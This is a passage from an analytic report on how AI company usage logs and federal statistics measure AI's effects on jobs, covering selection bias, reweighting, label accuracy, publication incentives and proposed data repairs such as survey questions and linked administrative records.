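This is much better, but it assumes that the vendor's customers outside technology are like other firms outside technology. They probably aren't, because they chose to buy an AI product. If only 10% of all firms outside technology use AI heavily, the correct answer is:

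0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%

Reweighting by industry cannot recover the 15%, because the vendor has no records of the firms that account for the difference. More detailed industry weights would help only if they happened to separate the keen firms from the rest.

The analyst can still work out how wrong the 19.5% might be. Suppose the vendor serves a fifth of the firms outside technology, and non-customers there use AI no more than customers do. The non-customers' rate of heavy use is then between 0% and 15%, which puts the national rate between 8.7% and 19.5%. To narrow that range, the vendor would need data on non-customers. A random survey of 400 of them would measure their rate to within about 2.8 percentage points at 95% confidence, while another million customers would add almost nothing, as Meng's identity implies.

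Errors in the public statistics matter less here. If technology firms made up 12% of the economy instead of 10%, the reweighted rate would rise from 19.5% to 20.4%. This 0.9-point increase is a fifth of the error from the missing firms.

Yin and Ogut reweighted the exposure score that Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory built by combining Claude use with the Eloundou score. The raw score ranks statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries among the most exposed occupations. After Yin and Ogut weighted each occupation by its share of the workforce, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers topped the list. They also used the scores to divide a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund. Under the raw score, $3.87 billion would go to occupations with above-median pay in which more than 60% of workers have degrees. The reweighted score would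 shift that money toward middle-wage jobs.

Reweighting also changed the estimates of AI's effect on employment. With the raw score, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with employment 0.14 percentage points lower after 2022. With the reweighted score, the difference was 0.01 points and not statistically significant. With Microsoft's Copilot score, reweighting reduced the difference from 0.19 to 0.11 points, and it remained significant.

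Yin and Ogut think Microsoft's result held up better because Copilot's users are more like the workforce. Microsoft's scoring method may be another reason. Partly to limit this kind of bias, Tomlinson and colleagues treat every activity above 0.05% of Copilot use alike, so a very common activity counts no more than one just above that threshold. None of these estimates is good evidence of AI's effect on jobs. Six of the ten measures Yin and Ogut tested failed a placebo test on the years before ChatGPT.

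Some measures don't survive reweighting at all. If a researcher uses an occupation's share of conversations as its exposure score, dividing by the representation ratio gives:

share of conversations ÷ (share of conversations ÷ share of jobs) = share of jobs

The result is just the size of the occupation, with no information about AI left in it.

Yin and Ogut recommend reporting the raw and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range. They prove that the range contains the true effect if selection within occupations runs in the same direction as selection between them. Their proof applies to a regression coefficient and doesn't carry over to a simple rate. In the invented example, selection runs in the same direction within and between industries, yet the true rate of 15% is below both the raw rate of 46.5% and the reweighted rate of 19.5%.

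### What changed in the product

A company's logs can change a lot even when the economy hasn't. In another invented example, an AI company records 1,000 conversations a week in its chat product. Then it launches a coding tool, and half of the coding work moves there. Later it lowers the limit on free use, and half of the personal conversations stop.

| Week | Coding | Writing | Personal | Total | Writing's share |
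|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either change | 400 | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| After the coding tool | 200 | 300 | 300 | 800 | 37.5% |
| After the lower free limit | 200 | 300 | 150 | 650 | 46% |

People use AI for writing as much as before, but writing's share of AI use has risen by half. Anyone who saw only the shares might conclude that AI was spreading among writers.

The new tool distorts the records in another way if it is an agent. Suppose it splits each of the 200 coding jobs that moved to it into ten smaller requests to the model, and the company labels each request separately. The logs now contain 2,200 coding records instead of 400 for the same amount of programming.

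Anthropic's data have both problems. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic says Claude Code splits coding work into smaller requests, which the company's system labels as distinct tasks. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in Claude's chat product and rose by 14% in its business traffic.

The same report shows how the calendar and new customers can affect the mix of conversations. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of chat conversations, personal use rose from 35% to 42%, and work stayed at 46%. Anthropic attributes part of the change to students on winter break and part to an influx of casual users. It also values each task by the wages of people who do it for a living, and the average value fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour. This was partly because people asked more questions about sports, the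 weather and home maintenance. Anthropic describes the drop as adoption spreading to lower-wage tasks, but these questions are weak evidence of how low-wage workers use AI in their jobs.

Such shifts affect research that uses the data. Yin and Ogut estimated the relationship between exposure and employment with each of Anthropic's five data releases, keeping everything else the same, including the employment data, which ended in 2024. One standard deviation of exposure was associated with employment 0.12 percentage points lower with the first release, from December 2024, and 0.22 points lower with the fifth, from February 2026. Between those two releases, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Reweighting removed about half of the variation between releases in the employment estimates, but only 15% in the estimates for labor force participation.

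Yin and Ogut also found that data from the consumer and business versions of Claude produced estimates with opposite signs. They attribute the difference to who uses each version, since both run on the same models and Anthropic labels both sets of data with the same classifier. But automated systems produce much of the business traffic and may divide one job into many requests, so the product's design could also contribute. The positive estimates from the business data were also not statistically significant, which weakens the evidence for a reversal.

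The company may also change how it measures use. In its June 2026 edition, Anthropic sampled more often and reported chat and Cowork conversations together but separately from business traffic. These changes are improvements, but researchers should treat them as a break in the series, much like the Census Bureau's new wording in 2025. Anthropic could connect the two parts of the series by running a sample of old conversations through the new system.

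Users of the data can check when the company launched products or changed prices, and be suspicious of any jump close to those dates. Counts are more informative than shares, and figures that combine all of a company's products are better than figures for one. A company could also report figures for only the accounts that were active throughout the period, as the ADP study does with firms. This would remove the effect of new customers, but people who stop using the product would still drop out of the data.

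### How accurate the labels are

Tomlinson and colleagues' model scored only about 0.40 in agreement with people after allowing for chance, yet the two agreed on well over 90% of labels. Both figures can be right because most possible labels are obviously wrong. Suppose two labelers each decide that an activity is present in 1% of cases, and they choose the same cases 40% of the time. They agree on 0.4% of cases where the activity is present and 98.4% where it is absent, or 98.8% in total. By chance alone they would have agreed on about 98.0%:

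(98.8 − 98.0) ÷ (100 − 98.0) = 0.4

A user who sees "over 90% agreement" should therefore check how often the labelers agreed when at least one of them thought the activity was present. In this example, they agreed in fewer than half of such cases.

Judging whether AI completed a task, as Microsoft does for its exposure scores, seems to be even harder. When Microsoft's researchers checked their classifier on a separate set of conversations, the agreement score between two people was only 0.25, and the classifier's agreement scores with people were 0.29 and 0.12. The classifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, but that agreement is too low to show that the classifier is right.

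Many errors come from the list of tasks, not the model. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) points out that O\*NET was designed mainly to help people look for work and plan careers, and proposes grouping activities into families of related tasks instead. An O\*NET task often combines an activity with the purpose it serves in a particular job, but a conversation usually reveals only the activity. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that include this task. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to shorten a contract is drafting a legal document, but a classifier that doesn't know she is a lawyer is likely to label it editing.

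Company logs make AI use look more concentrated than it is. In the logs of Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, the ten most common tasks account for 46% to 61% of use. In Bick and colleagues' survey, which asks workers about the tasks in their own occupation, the top ten account for 22%. The survey could make use look less concentrated than it is, because it shows each worker at most ten tasks. A nurse who uses AI to edit the hospital newsletter, for example, can't report it if editing isn't on her list.

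A correct task label can still point to the wrong occupation. For *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI linked messages to the occupations users reported when setting up business accounts. Excluding generic work such as emails, 43.5% of messages were about tasks that belong to an occupation other than the user's. The share ranged from 28% to 77% depending on the user's occupation.

Researchers can get different results from the same logs by changing the task list. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) sorted ChatGPT conversations using the 64 categories of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. The sample was about 100,000 conversations from January 2025 to June 2026, of which 36,896 remained after the researchers removed schoolwork, conversations with no clear purpose and those that matched no Upwork task. All the shares in the paper therefore cover little more than a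 third of the sample.

Small decisions about how to add up the labels can reverse a trend. In Anthropic's figures, computer and mathematical tasks fell from 37.2% of Claude conversations in the first release, reported by Handa and colleagues, to 35% in February 2026. Yin and Ogut calculated that the share rose from 28% to 32% between the same two periods, most likely because they divided tasks shared by several occupations differently.

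Results also depend on the unit of measurement. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues found that some kinds of work reach many users of ChatGPT Enterprise but account for few of its messages. The share of users better measures how widely a use has spread, and the share of messages how intensive that use is.

A company can make its labels easier to check by publishing its instructions to the classifier and the classifier's results on a set of conversations labeled by several people. Anyone using the data without this information should rely only on broad categories and treat small differences as noise.

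### Whether another source agrees

Agreement between two sources is useful evidence only if they don't share errors. Yin and Ogut found that Anthropic's releases correlated at 0.84 to 0.98 with each other, but at no more than 0.41 with what workers reported in the survey. The releases agree with each other mainly because they cover similar customers and use the same method.

Two sources may also be connected in less obvious ways. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) describes an open exposure index with an optional step that adjusts it to match Claude use. The adjustment favors models that give low scores wherever people don't use Claude, whether or not AI could help there. Comparing the adjusted index with Claude's logs would therefore prove little. BLS's exposure categories are a similarly weak check on Microsoft's data because BLS uses Microsoft's scores to make them.

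Bick and colleagues compared four independent measures of which tasks people use AI for, taken from their own survey and the logs of Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. The correlation between any two was below 0.4. They conclude that occupation scores built from such logs are probably inaccurate, and list several studies that have used them, including those by Edlich and Slok, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the Yale Budget Lab and Anthropic's own economists.

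The disagreement is large enough to change the estimated relationship between AI exposure and job growth. Yin and Ogut compared exposure with BLS's projections of each occupation's growth from 2024 to 2034, keeping the occupations and method the same and changing only the measure of AI use. The table shows the difference in projected growth over the decade for an occupation one standard deviation more exposed.

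| Measure of AI use | Difference in projected growth |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | −1.50 points |
| Anthropic's exposure score | −0.70 points |
| Anthropic's exposure score, reweighted to the workforce | −0.38 points |
| Survey of workers | +1.67 points |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | +1.74 points |

A researcher using Copilot data would report that the occupations most exposed to AI will grow more slowly than others, while one using ChatGPT data would report that they will grow faster. The measures aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI publishes figures for only 22 broad occupational groups, so software developers and actuaries get the same score. The ChatGPT measure is also just a share of conversations, while Anthropic's score includes ratings of what AI can do. But the survey, which has neither problem, gives nearly the same result as ChatGPT and the opposite of the others. A claim that reverses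 when another company's data is used is not ready for use in policy.

The sources agree more closely on broad activities. Writing is the most common use at work in both OpenAI's logs and earlier rounds of the survey, although the logs cover ChatGPT users and the survey covers workers in general. Bick and colleagues suggest that researchers use logs to study basic activities such as writing instead of detailed O\*NET tasks.

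Comparing a company's own products can also be a useful check. Microsoft applied the same list of 332 activities to conversations with its free chatbot and with the version it sells to workplaces. Conversations with the free version averaged about three activities on the user's side and six on the AI's. For the workplace version, Counts and colleagues found 1.7 and 3.3. Workplace conversations may cover fewer activities, or the newer classifier may be stricter, so a change in labeling could be mistaken for a difference between home and work.

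### Who decides what is published

AI companies benefit from research that shows many people using their products for valuable work. Research that shows workers losing their jobs could lead to regulation or bad publicity. These incentives can influence which questions the companies' economists study, which results they publish and how they describe them, even if the published figures are accurate.

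The clearest allegation of this kind concerns OpenAI. In late 2025 WIRED reported that the company had become more guarded about publishing negative findings from its economic research team, such as results on jobs AI might replace. Tom Cunningham, a researcher on the team, left in September and wrote in a farewell message that the team faced a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other member of the team had left. Cunningham now works at METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

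Both articles rely on WIRED and its unnamed sources, so they count as one report. Cunningham was well placed to know, since he was a lead researcher on OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT. But his message describes pressure on the team in general, and the accounts identify no finished study that OpenAI suppressed. Outsiders can't check whether it suppressed one, because they don't know which studies a company started and never released. The allegation is a stronger reason to be cautious about what is missing from OpenAI's research than to doubt the numbers it has published.

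Outside researchers provide some protection against bias, and open data provide more. David Deming, a Harvard economist, worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT study and later helped show that too many conversations in logs, including ChatGPT's, end up in generic categories. Yin and Ogut could test Anthropic's exposure score only because the company had published the data behind it over several releases. They had less data from OpenAI, and Bick and colleagues left Google out of their comparison because its task-level data aren't public. The company with the most published criticism may therefore be the one that shares the most data.

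A company can also end access at any time, as ADP did with the Federal Reserve. Researchers can still use data they have already downloaded, but no outsider can make a company produce the next release.

Anthropic has published results that could be read as unflattering. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own staff released on October 16, 2026, found that juniors made up a shrinking share of technical hires as the company came to rely on AI agents. Their share of those hires fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025, and their share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, according to the passage quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). In an April 2026 staff survey, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they had cut hiring because of AI, according to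 a Chinese news account, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

These are shares, and Anthropic roughly tripled in size over about a year. If its technical staff also tripled while the junior share fell from 21% to 14%, the number of junior technical workers would have doubled, for example from 210 out of 1,000 to 420 out of 3,000. The study is therefore evidence that a fast-growing company changed whom it hired, not that it eliminated junior jobs.

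AI may not be the whole reason for the change either. A company that becomes famous and well funded can attract more experienced applicants and may prefer them anyway. The managers' answers support the AI explanation, but the managers work for a company that sells AI and expects its staff to use it. The study also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that the adopters then produced much more code. It acknowledges that the timing of adoption wasn't random, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary. Engineers about to start a big coding project might have been the first to try an agent.

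Outside researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing because Anthropic was expected to go public soon (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026)). Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. The criticism has some merit, because a finding that AI agents do the work of junior engineers is bad news for graduates but also an advertisement to employers and investors. The same applies to Anthropic's interviews with its customers, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

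The study is still useful, but a result that could reduce the company's sales, such as a finding that customers save little time, would be stronger evidence of independence. OpenAI published a result close to this in GDPval, which showed that most of GPT-5's speed advantage disappears once experts check its work and redo the failures.

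## Choosing repairs to the public data

AI companies decide what to publish about their own customers, so economists who want a dependable record of AI's effects have mostly asked the government to improve its own statistics. The table compares the proposals by what each would reveal about AI, how soon it would do so, what law or agreement it needs, and how far it had progressed by December 2026. It omits cost because few of the proposals estimate it. The dates for results are rough and assume that work starts in early 2027.

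| Repair | What it would reveal | Earliest results | Approval needed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI questions in the household survey | Which workers use AI, with their jobs and pay | Late 2027 | White House budget office | Requested by senators and economists |
| AI questions in the American Time Use Survey | Which activities people use AI for | Mid-2028 | White House budget office | Planned for January 2027 |
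| AI questions in JOLTS | Hires and layoffs at employers that use AI | 2028 | White House budget office | Requested by senators |
| Yearly AI questions in the Annual Business Survey | How firms use AI and how it affects staffing | 2029 | White House budget office | Proposed |
| Online answering in the household survey | Nothing directly, but it could slow the loss of respondents | 2027 or later | White House budget office | In development, with delays |
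| Occupation codes in unemployment insurance records | Jobs and pay by occupation for nearly all employees | About 2030 nationally | State laws or a federal one | Required in Washington State |
| Occupations from tax returns | Much the same, once a year | 2028 | Internal Revenue Service | Trial database exists |
| National Directory of New Hires | Hiring, within weeks | 2029 | Probably Congress | Proposed |
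| Linking firms' AI answers to their workers' records | Hiring at firms with and without AI | Late 2027 | Mostly existing powers | Proposed |
| Data from AI companies | Which firms buy AI and what for | Depends on the companies | An agreement with each company | Agreements signed, no statistics yet |
| Data from payroll companies | Jobs and pay, within weeks | Depends on the companies | A contract with each company | BLS commissioner wants research |

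### Who is asking for what

In September 2025 more than 40 economists and policy experts, including the former Federal Reserve chairs Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, wrote to the labor secretary (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Letter to Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer*, 2025). They asked her to address falling response rates in the household survey, enlarge its sample, and add a supplement on AI that covered entry-level work and training.

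Nine senators, led by Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, wrote to the Labor Department, BLS and the Census Bureau on March 5, 2026 (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026). They suggested adding AI questions to the household survey and expanding JOLTS. They also named the National Longitudinal Survey, in which BLS follows the same people for decades from their youth. The senators cited a provision in the 2026 spending law that encouraged BLS to evaluate AI's effects on jobs. The Labor Department replied that it was reviewing the letter, according to FedScoop.

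The most detailed plans come from think tanks. Goldschlag's report for the Economic Innovation Group makes eleven recommendations. Sam Manning of GovAI, an AI policy research group, proposed in *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* that the Labor Department's planned research hub collect data and publish frequent analyses. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), which Goldschlag credits to Manning, includes draft survey questions. Manning also signed the economists' letter and commented on Goldschlag's report, so the agreement among these groups partly reflects the views of the same people.

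### New questions in existing surveys

The Foundation for American Innovation proposes three monthly questions for the household survey: whether a worker used generative AI for work in the past month, how often, and whether the employer provided it. The survey reaches about 47,000 workers a month. With the design effect of 1.5 assumed earlier, it would measure a 40% adoption rate to within about half a percentage point. For an occupation of 100,000 people, with about 29 respondents, the margin of error would be about 18 points.

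Interviewers return to the same households a year later, so researchers could see whether people who used AI at work were more or less likely than others to keep their jobs. But someone who has never been hired can't report using AI at work, so the questions would miss graduates looking for a first job.

BLS is starting with the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for everything they did over 24 hours. It plans to add AI questions for two years from January 2027 if the White House budget office approves them, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026). Respondents have already answered the household survey, so BLS knows their age and education. The time use survey covers only about 8,000 people a year, and BLS usually publishes the results the following summer. The new questions should show whether people use AI for tasks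 such as writing reports or planning dinners, but not whether anyone lost a job.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) published its proposal for the new questions on July 10 and accepted comments until September 8. Its schedule suggests that even a set of questions that meets no obstacles needs about six months between the proposal and the first interview.

A new group of young people enters the National Longitudinal Survey in 2027, and BLS was testing the questionnaire in 2026. If the questionnaire leaves out AI, researchers will have no baseline data on people whose whole careers come after ChatGPT. The Foundation for American Innovation therefore treats adding AI questions as urgent, although their main value would come years later.

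Reformers disagree about what to add to JOLTS. The senators wanted employers to report how many of their hires, job postings and layoffs resulted from AI, along with the occupations and wages of the people they hired and lost. Manning and Goldschlag both think unemployment insurance records are a better source of data on occupations. Goldschlag still wants AI questions in JOLTS, but Manning would give them a low priority because only 7,000 to 8,000 employers complete the survey each month.

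Manning's concern is strongest for layoffs. Suppose AI caused 17,000 layoffs in a month, 1% of the JOLTS total, with ten at each affected worksite. A random sample of 7,500 of the country's roughly 12 million worksites would include about one of the 1,700 affected. JOLTS samples large worksites more heavily, so it would find a few more, but not enough for a reliable count. Asking only whether the employer uses AI would work better. About a quarter would probably say yes, and BLS could compare their hiring rates with those of other employers.

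Goldschlag would also ask a fixed set of core AI questions in the Annual Business Survey every year. That would end the gaps in the series but not the two-year delay. The biweekly business survey, the BTOS, is much faster, and a bill by Senator Mark Kelly would require AI questions in it every quarter for ten years. The bill would also write JOLTS, the time-use survey and the longitudinal surveys into law, because no statute expressly authorizes them now, according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (2026). In September 2026 the Census Bureau was already taking comments on further changes to the BTOS, covering AI's economic effects and business uncertainty, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026).

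Online answering is meant to keep people in the household survey who won't open the door or pick up the phone, though it would add no information about AI. BLS and the Census Bureau planned to introduce it in 2027, but the delays that officials described to GAO make a later date quite possible. One risk is that people may describe their work differently on a screen than to an interviewer. If the new version shifted measured unemployment by 0.2 percentage points, or about 340,000 people, the shift would exceed the number AI put out of work over eight months in the earlier example, at 40,000 more people each month. The agencies can measure the shift by running both versions side by side for a while, which costs money.

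### Occupation codes in administrative records

Unlike most states, Washington already requires employers to include each worker's occupation code in their unemployment insurance records. The state has about 2% of US jobs, so if an occupation of 100,000 people were spread evenly across the country, Washington's records would cover about 2,000 of them, while the household survey includes 29 nationwide. But Washington has unusually many software companies, so its records are more useful for testing the method than for tracking national trends.

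These records have no sampling error, but employers can choose the wrong occupation code. If employers recoded 2% of the roughly 1.8 million software developers in the United States into a neighboring category of 100,000 people, that category would appear to grow by 36%. A payroll company that updated its list of job titles could cause such a shift overnight. Manning therefore wants federal standards for how employers report occupations, and suggests that language models could help match job titles to codes. A House committee's draft spending bill for 2027 recommends that the Labor Department develop common standards for the states.

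The federal government has little direct power over what states collect. Congress could require occupation codes, pay states to modernize their systems, or offer a model law that states could adopt. Any of these would take years. Employers would have to fill in a few more fields on a form they already file, which is less work than describing every hire and departure in a survey.

Goldschlag's alternative is to take occupations from federal tax returns, on which people write what they do for a living. Bryant and colleagues (2024) have already built a database that combines these entries with answers to the American Community Survey. Employers would not have to report anything new, and the database could include freelancers. But taxpayers enter one occupation a year in their own words, and someone who lost a programming job in January may still write "programmer" in April. The Census Bureau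 would need approval to use the entries and would have to match them to the right worker and job.

If the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) included occupations, they could show how many people each occupation gained or lost by age, industry and place. But the Commerce Department's ban on noise infusion limits how much of this the Census Bureau could publish. If a county's hospitals employed 60 people aged 22 to 24 in 20 occupations, each occupation would average three people, and the bureau would have to withhold or merge most of the figures. National and state tables would lose less detail.

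The QWI also appear four to nine months late. The National Directory of New Hires could shorten the wait for hiring figures. Employers must report each new hire to their state within 20 days, and states pass the reports on at least twice a month, so most hires reach the directory within about five weeks. The directory also includes unemployment benefit claims. But Congress created it to help collect child support and limited who may use it and for what, so the Census Bureau would probably need a change in the law to produce regular statistics from it.

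### Linking what firms report to what happens to their workers

The Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, and it holds the records behind the QWI. Goldschlag proposes linking the survey answers to those records. The bureau would identify each firm that answered the BTOS or the Annual Business Survey, find its workers in the unemployment insurance records, and compare hiring and departures at firms that use AI and firms that don't. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, made the same request at a Senate hearing in July 2026, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

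Nobody would have to answer another question. The records would also include firms that ignored the survey, so the bureau could check whether those firms were growing or shrinking differently from firms that replied. This would directly test for one kind of nonresponse bias.

Linked records would still not prove that AI caused the differences. A firm may adopt AI because it is already restructuring, and some respondents don't know whether their firm uses it. But the bureau could follow each firm from before it reported using AI, which would replace exposure scores with a record of which firms adopted AI and when.

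### What confidentiality law allows

Several federal laws determine which agencies may hold and combine such records. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) protects data that an agency collects under a promise to use them only for statistics. Officials can't use those data to tax, investigate or regulate the company that supplied them, and an employee who knowingly discloses an identifiable record can face up to five years in prison. Title 13 of the US Code puts similar duties on the Census Bureau.

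CIPSEA also lets BLS, BEA and the Census Bureau share business data with one another. The tax code is stricter and gives the Census Bureau access to some tax information but BLS very little. The Census Bureau's list of businesses relies heavily on tax records. Any project that combines data on AI use with tax data would therefore be easier to run at the Census Bureau. The states own the unemployment insurance records, and each state signs its own agreement with the Census Bureau.

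An AI company could use the same protections to share its list of business customers. The bureau would match the names to its own records and publish totals for groups of firms, without telling the company anything about individual customers. Because the bureau also knows about the firms missing from the list, this would address the selection problem that reweighting alone can't solve.

One AI company's customer list would not be enough, because some firms not on it use a rival's AI. Suppose 25% of all firms use AI, 5% are the company's customers, and AI cuts junior hiring by 10% at firms that use it. Among firms not on the list, 21% (20 ÷ 95) use a rival's AI, so junior hiring across those firms falls by an average of 2.1%. The measured gap between customers and other firms would be 7.9 percentage points instead of 10. Combining several AI companies' lists would remove most of the error.

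### A common standard, and the risk of losing a supplier

If the companies shared usage statistics instead of customer lists, agencies would need a standard to make the figures comparable. It would have to specify whether to count messages or conversations, which list of tasks to use, how to divide a task that several occupations share, and how to count an agent that splits one job into many requests. Goldschlag wants statistical agencies to help the AI companies write this standard. He doubts that the companies know enough to assign their customers to industries, which the Census Bureau could do through a data-sharing agreement.

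The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would let AI companies and business users send the Labor Department combined figures on how people use AI, including use by task, by place and over time. Senators Warner and Ted Budd introduced the bill on April 30, 2026. Participation would be voluntary, and a company could submit up to two years of past data and then report regularly.

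Agencies could also buy data from payroll companies. Goldschlag thinks they wouldn't need to if the QWI included occupations, because the QWI's delay of about three quarters is short enough for studying AI. Manning wants payroll companies to share data as well. The Federal Reserve has a stronger reason to want payroll data, because it sets interest rates every few weeks. In the summer of 2026 its chair, Kevin Warsh, set up a task force to look for faster sources of data.

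ADP's decision to stop supplying data to the Fed shows that an agency relying on one company could lose a monthly series without warning. A contract could require a year's notice and let the agency keep the data it had already received. Using two suppliers would reduce the risk further. Keeping its own survey would protect the agency best, because a closed survey is slow to rebuild.

### Whether the AI Workforce Research Hub is operating

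The White House's AI Action Plan directed the Labor Department to create an AI Workforce Research Hub that would produce recurring analyses of AI's effects on workers. In November 2025 the department planned to launch the hub in January, according to its *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce* (2025). In late April 2026 the department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, was still promising a launch in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026).

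In August, acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling said the Department of Labor had signed data-sharing memorandums with companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon. He promised to publish the findings, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). The department's *AI Workforce Hub* page lists 41 founding partners, but it describes the Hub's work in the future tense and contains no data or reports yet.

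The partners include LinkedIn, Lightcast, Ramp, Walmart, and the payroll software companies UKG and Workday. ADP and Anthropic are not among them, although the best-known study of young workers uses ADP's records and many exposure scores use Anthropic's logs.

The Hub's place in the government could also cause problems. BLS is part of the Labor Department, but the department is a policy body headed by a political appointee. Sonderling told Axios that he expected AI to change and create jobs, and he shares the administration's doubts that it will cause widespread job losses. If BLS or the Census Bureau held the data under CIPSEA and published results on a fixed schedule, companies would have stronger protection, and readers would have less reason to suspect officials of withholding unwelcome findings.

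### Voluntary or mandatory reporting

Voluntary sharing can start quickly, and companies may give more detail when they don't fear a penalty. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has endorsed the Warner–Budd bill. But a company whose customers are cutting jobs can refuse to take part, or stop when the figures become embarrassing, and nobody can tell what the missing companies would have reported.

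A legal requirement would reach those companies, and so would a single definition of AI use. At the July hearing Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, urged Congress to set standard definitions. The drawbacks are more paperwork and the risk of useless answers, as happened when no employer ticked the AI box on New York's layoff notices.

Some bills combine the two approaches. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, sponsored by Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper, would encourage companies to share data on adoption but require them to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. It would be better to require employers to report facts they already have, such as each worker's occupation and hours, and to use confidential surveys to ask for their judgments about AI's role. An employer can look up a job title, but it may not know whether AI caused a layoff, or may have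 reasons not to admit it.

Like the layoff-reporting bills, all of these will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

### New questions or core funding first

The economists who signed the 2025 letter wanted both a larger household survey and an AI supplement, but agencies with shrinking budgets may have to choose. Adding a question costs little, but agencies can't go back and ask it in earlier years. If BLS had added three AI questions in 2023, researchers would now have a baseline from before most firms adopted AI.

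The case for core funding is that every survey question about AI depends on the survey it is part of. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has told people who asked for a larger time-use survey that it can't afford one, and that new questions need a sponsor. Extra questions also lengthen the interview, which could discourage more people from responding.

Spending more on the household survey's sample would do little to reveal AI's effect on small groups. In April 2026 a group of senators asked for $10 million to enlarge the sample (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026). In 2024, $6 million was enough to avert a 6% cut, so $10 million might buy a 10% increase. For a group with 500 respondents, that would lower the minimum detectable change from 12.7% to 12.1%. Halving the minimum detectable change would require four times the sample, which would cost about $300 million a year by the same rough arithmetic.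 That is more than 40% of BLS's 2026 budget of about $708.5 million.

Core funding is still necessary because the household survey is the main public source on people who are self-employed or have no job, and because analysts use public surveys to reweight private data. It should come first if an agency would otherwise have to cut a sample or drop a series. If the core surveys are secure, analysts will learn more about AI's effects if additional money goes to administrative records.

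### Choosing two repairs

Suppose the Census Bureau can pay for only two repairs and wants to know whether firms that adopt AI hire fewer young people in exposed occupations. Adding AI questions to the household survey would mostly confirm an adoption rate that the Real-Time Population Survey already estimates, and JOLTS covers too few employers. Using the directory of new hires would probably require Congress to act, and an AI company can withdraw its data.

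The bureau should start by linking firms' AI answers to their workers' records, because it already has both. The BTOS supplement of winter 2025–26 drew about 117,000 replies, or 2% of firms with employees. If those firms employed 2% of private-sector workers, they had about 2.7 million, of whom about 190,000 would be aged 22 to 25. Suppose a third of these young people work in exposed occupations. Since firms with AI employed 32% of workers, the comparison would cover about 20,000 young people in exposed jobs at firms with AI and 43,000 at firms without it. Employment at one firm tends to rise or fall together, so the design effect should be much larger than the household survey's. With a value of 10, the smallest detectable gap is:

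1.645 × √2 × √(10 ÷ 20,000 + 10 ÷ 43,000) = 6.3%

For two groups of 500 in the household survey, the figure was 18%. A gap of 16% would be clear in the linked records but easy to miss in the survey.

The calculation assumes that the bureau knows which young people have exposed jobs, so the other repair should be adding occupation codes. Without them, the linked records could show that firms with AI hired fewer people under 26, but not whether the drop was in programmers or warehouse workers. The bureau could try the method on Washington's records while other states decide whether to follow. If few do, it could instead use occupations from tax returns, though these are less precise and arrive only once a year.

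If the BTOS were losing respondents quickly, the bureau would do better to postpone the occupation codes and spend the money on getting firms to reply, because the linked records can be sorted by AI use only for firms that answer the survey.
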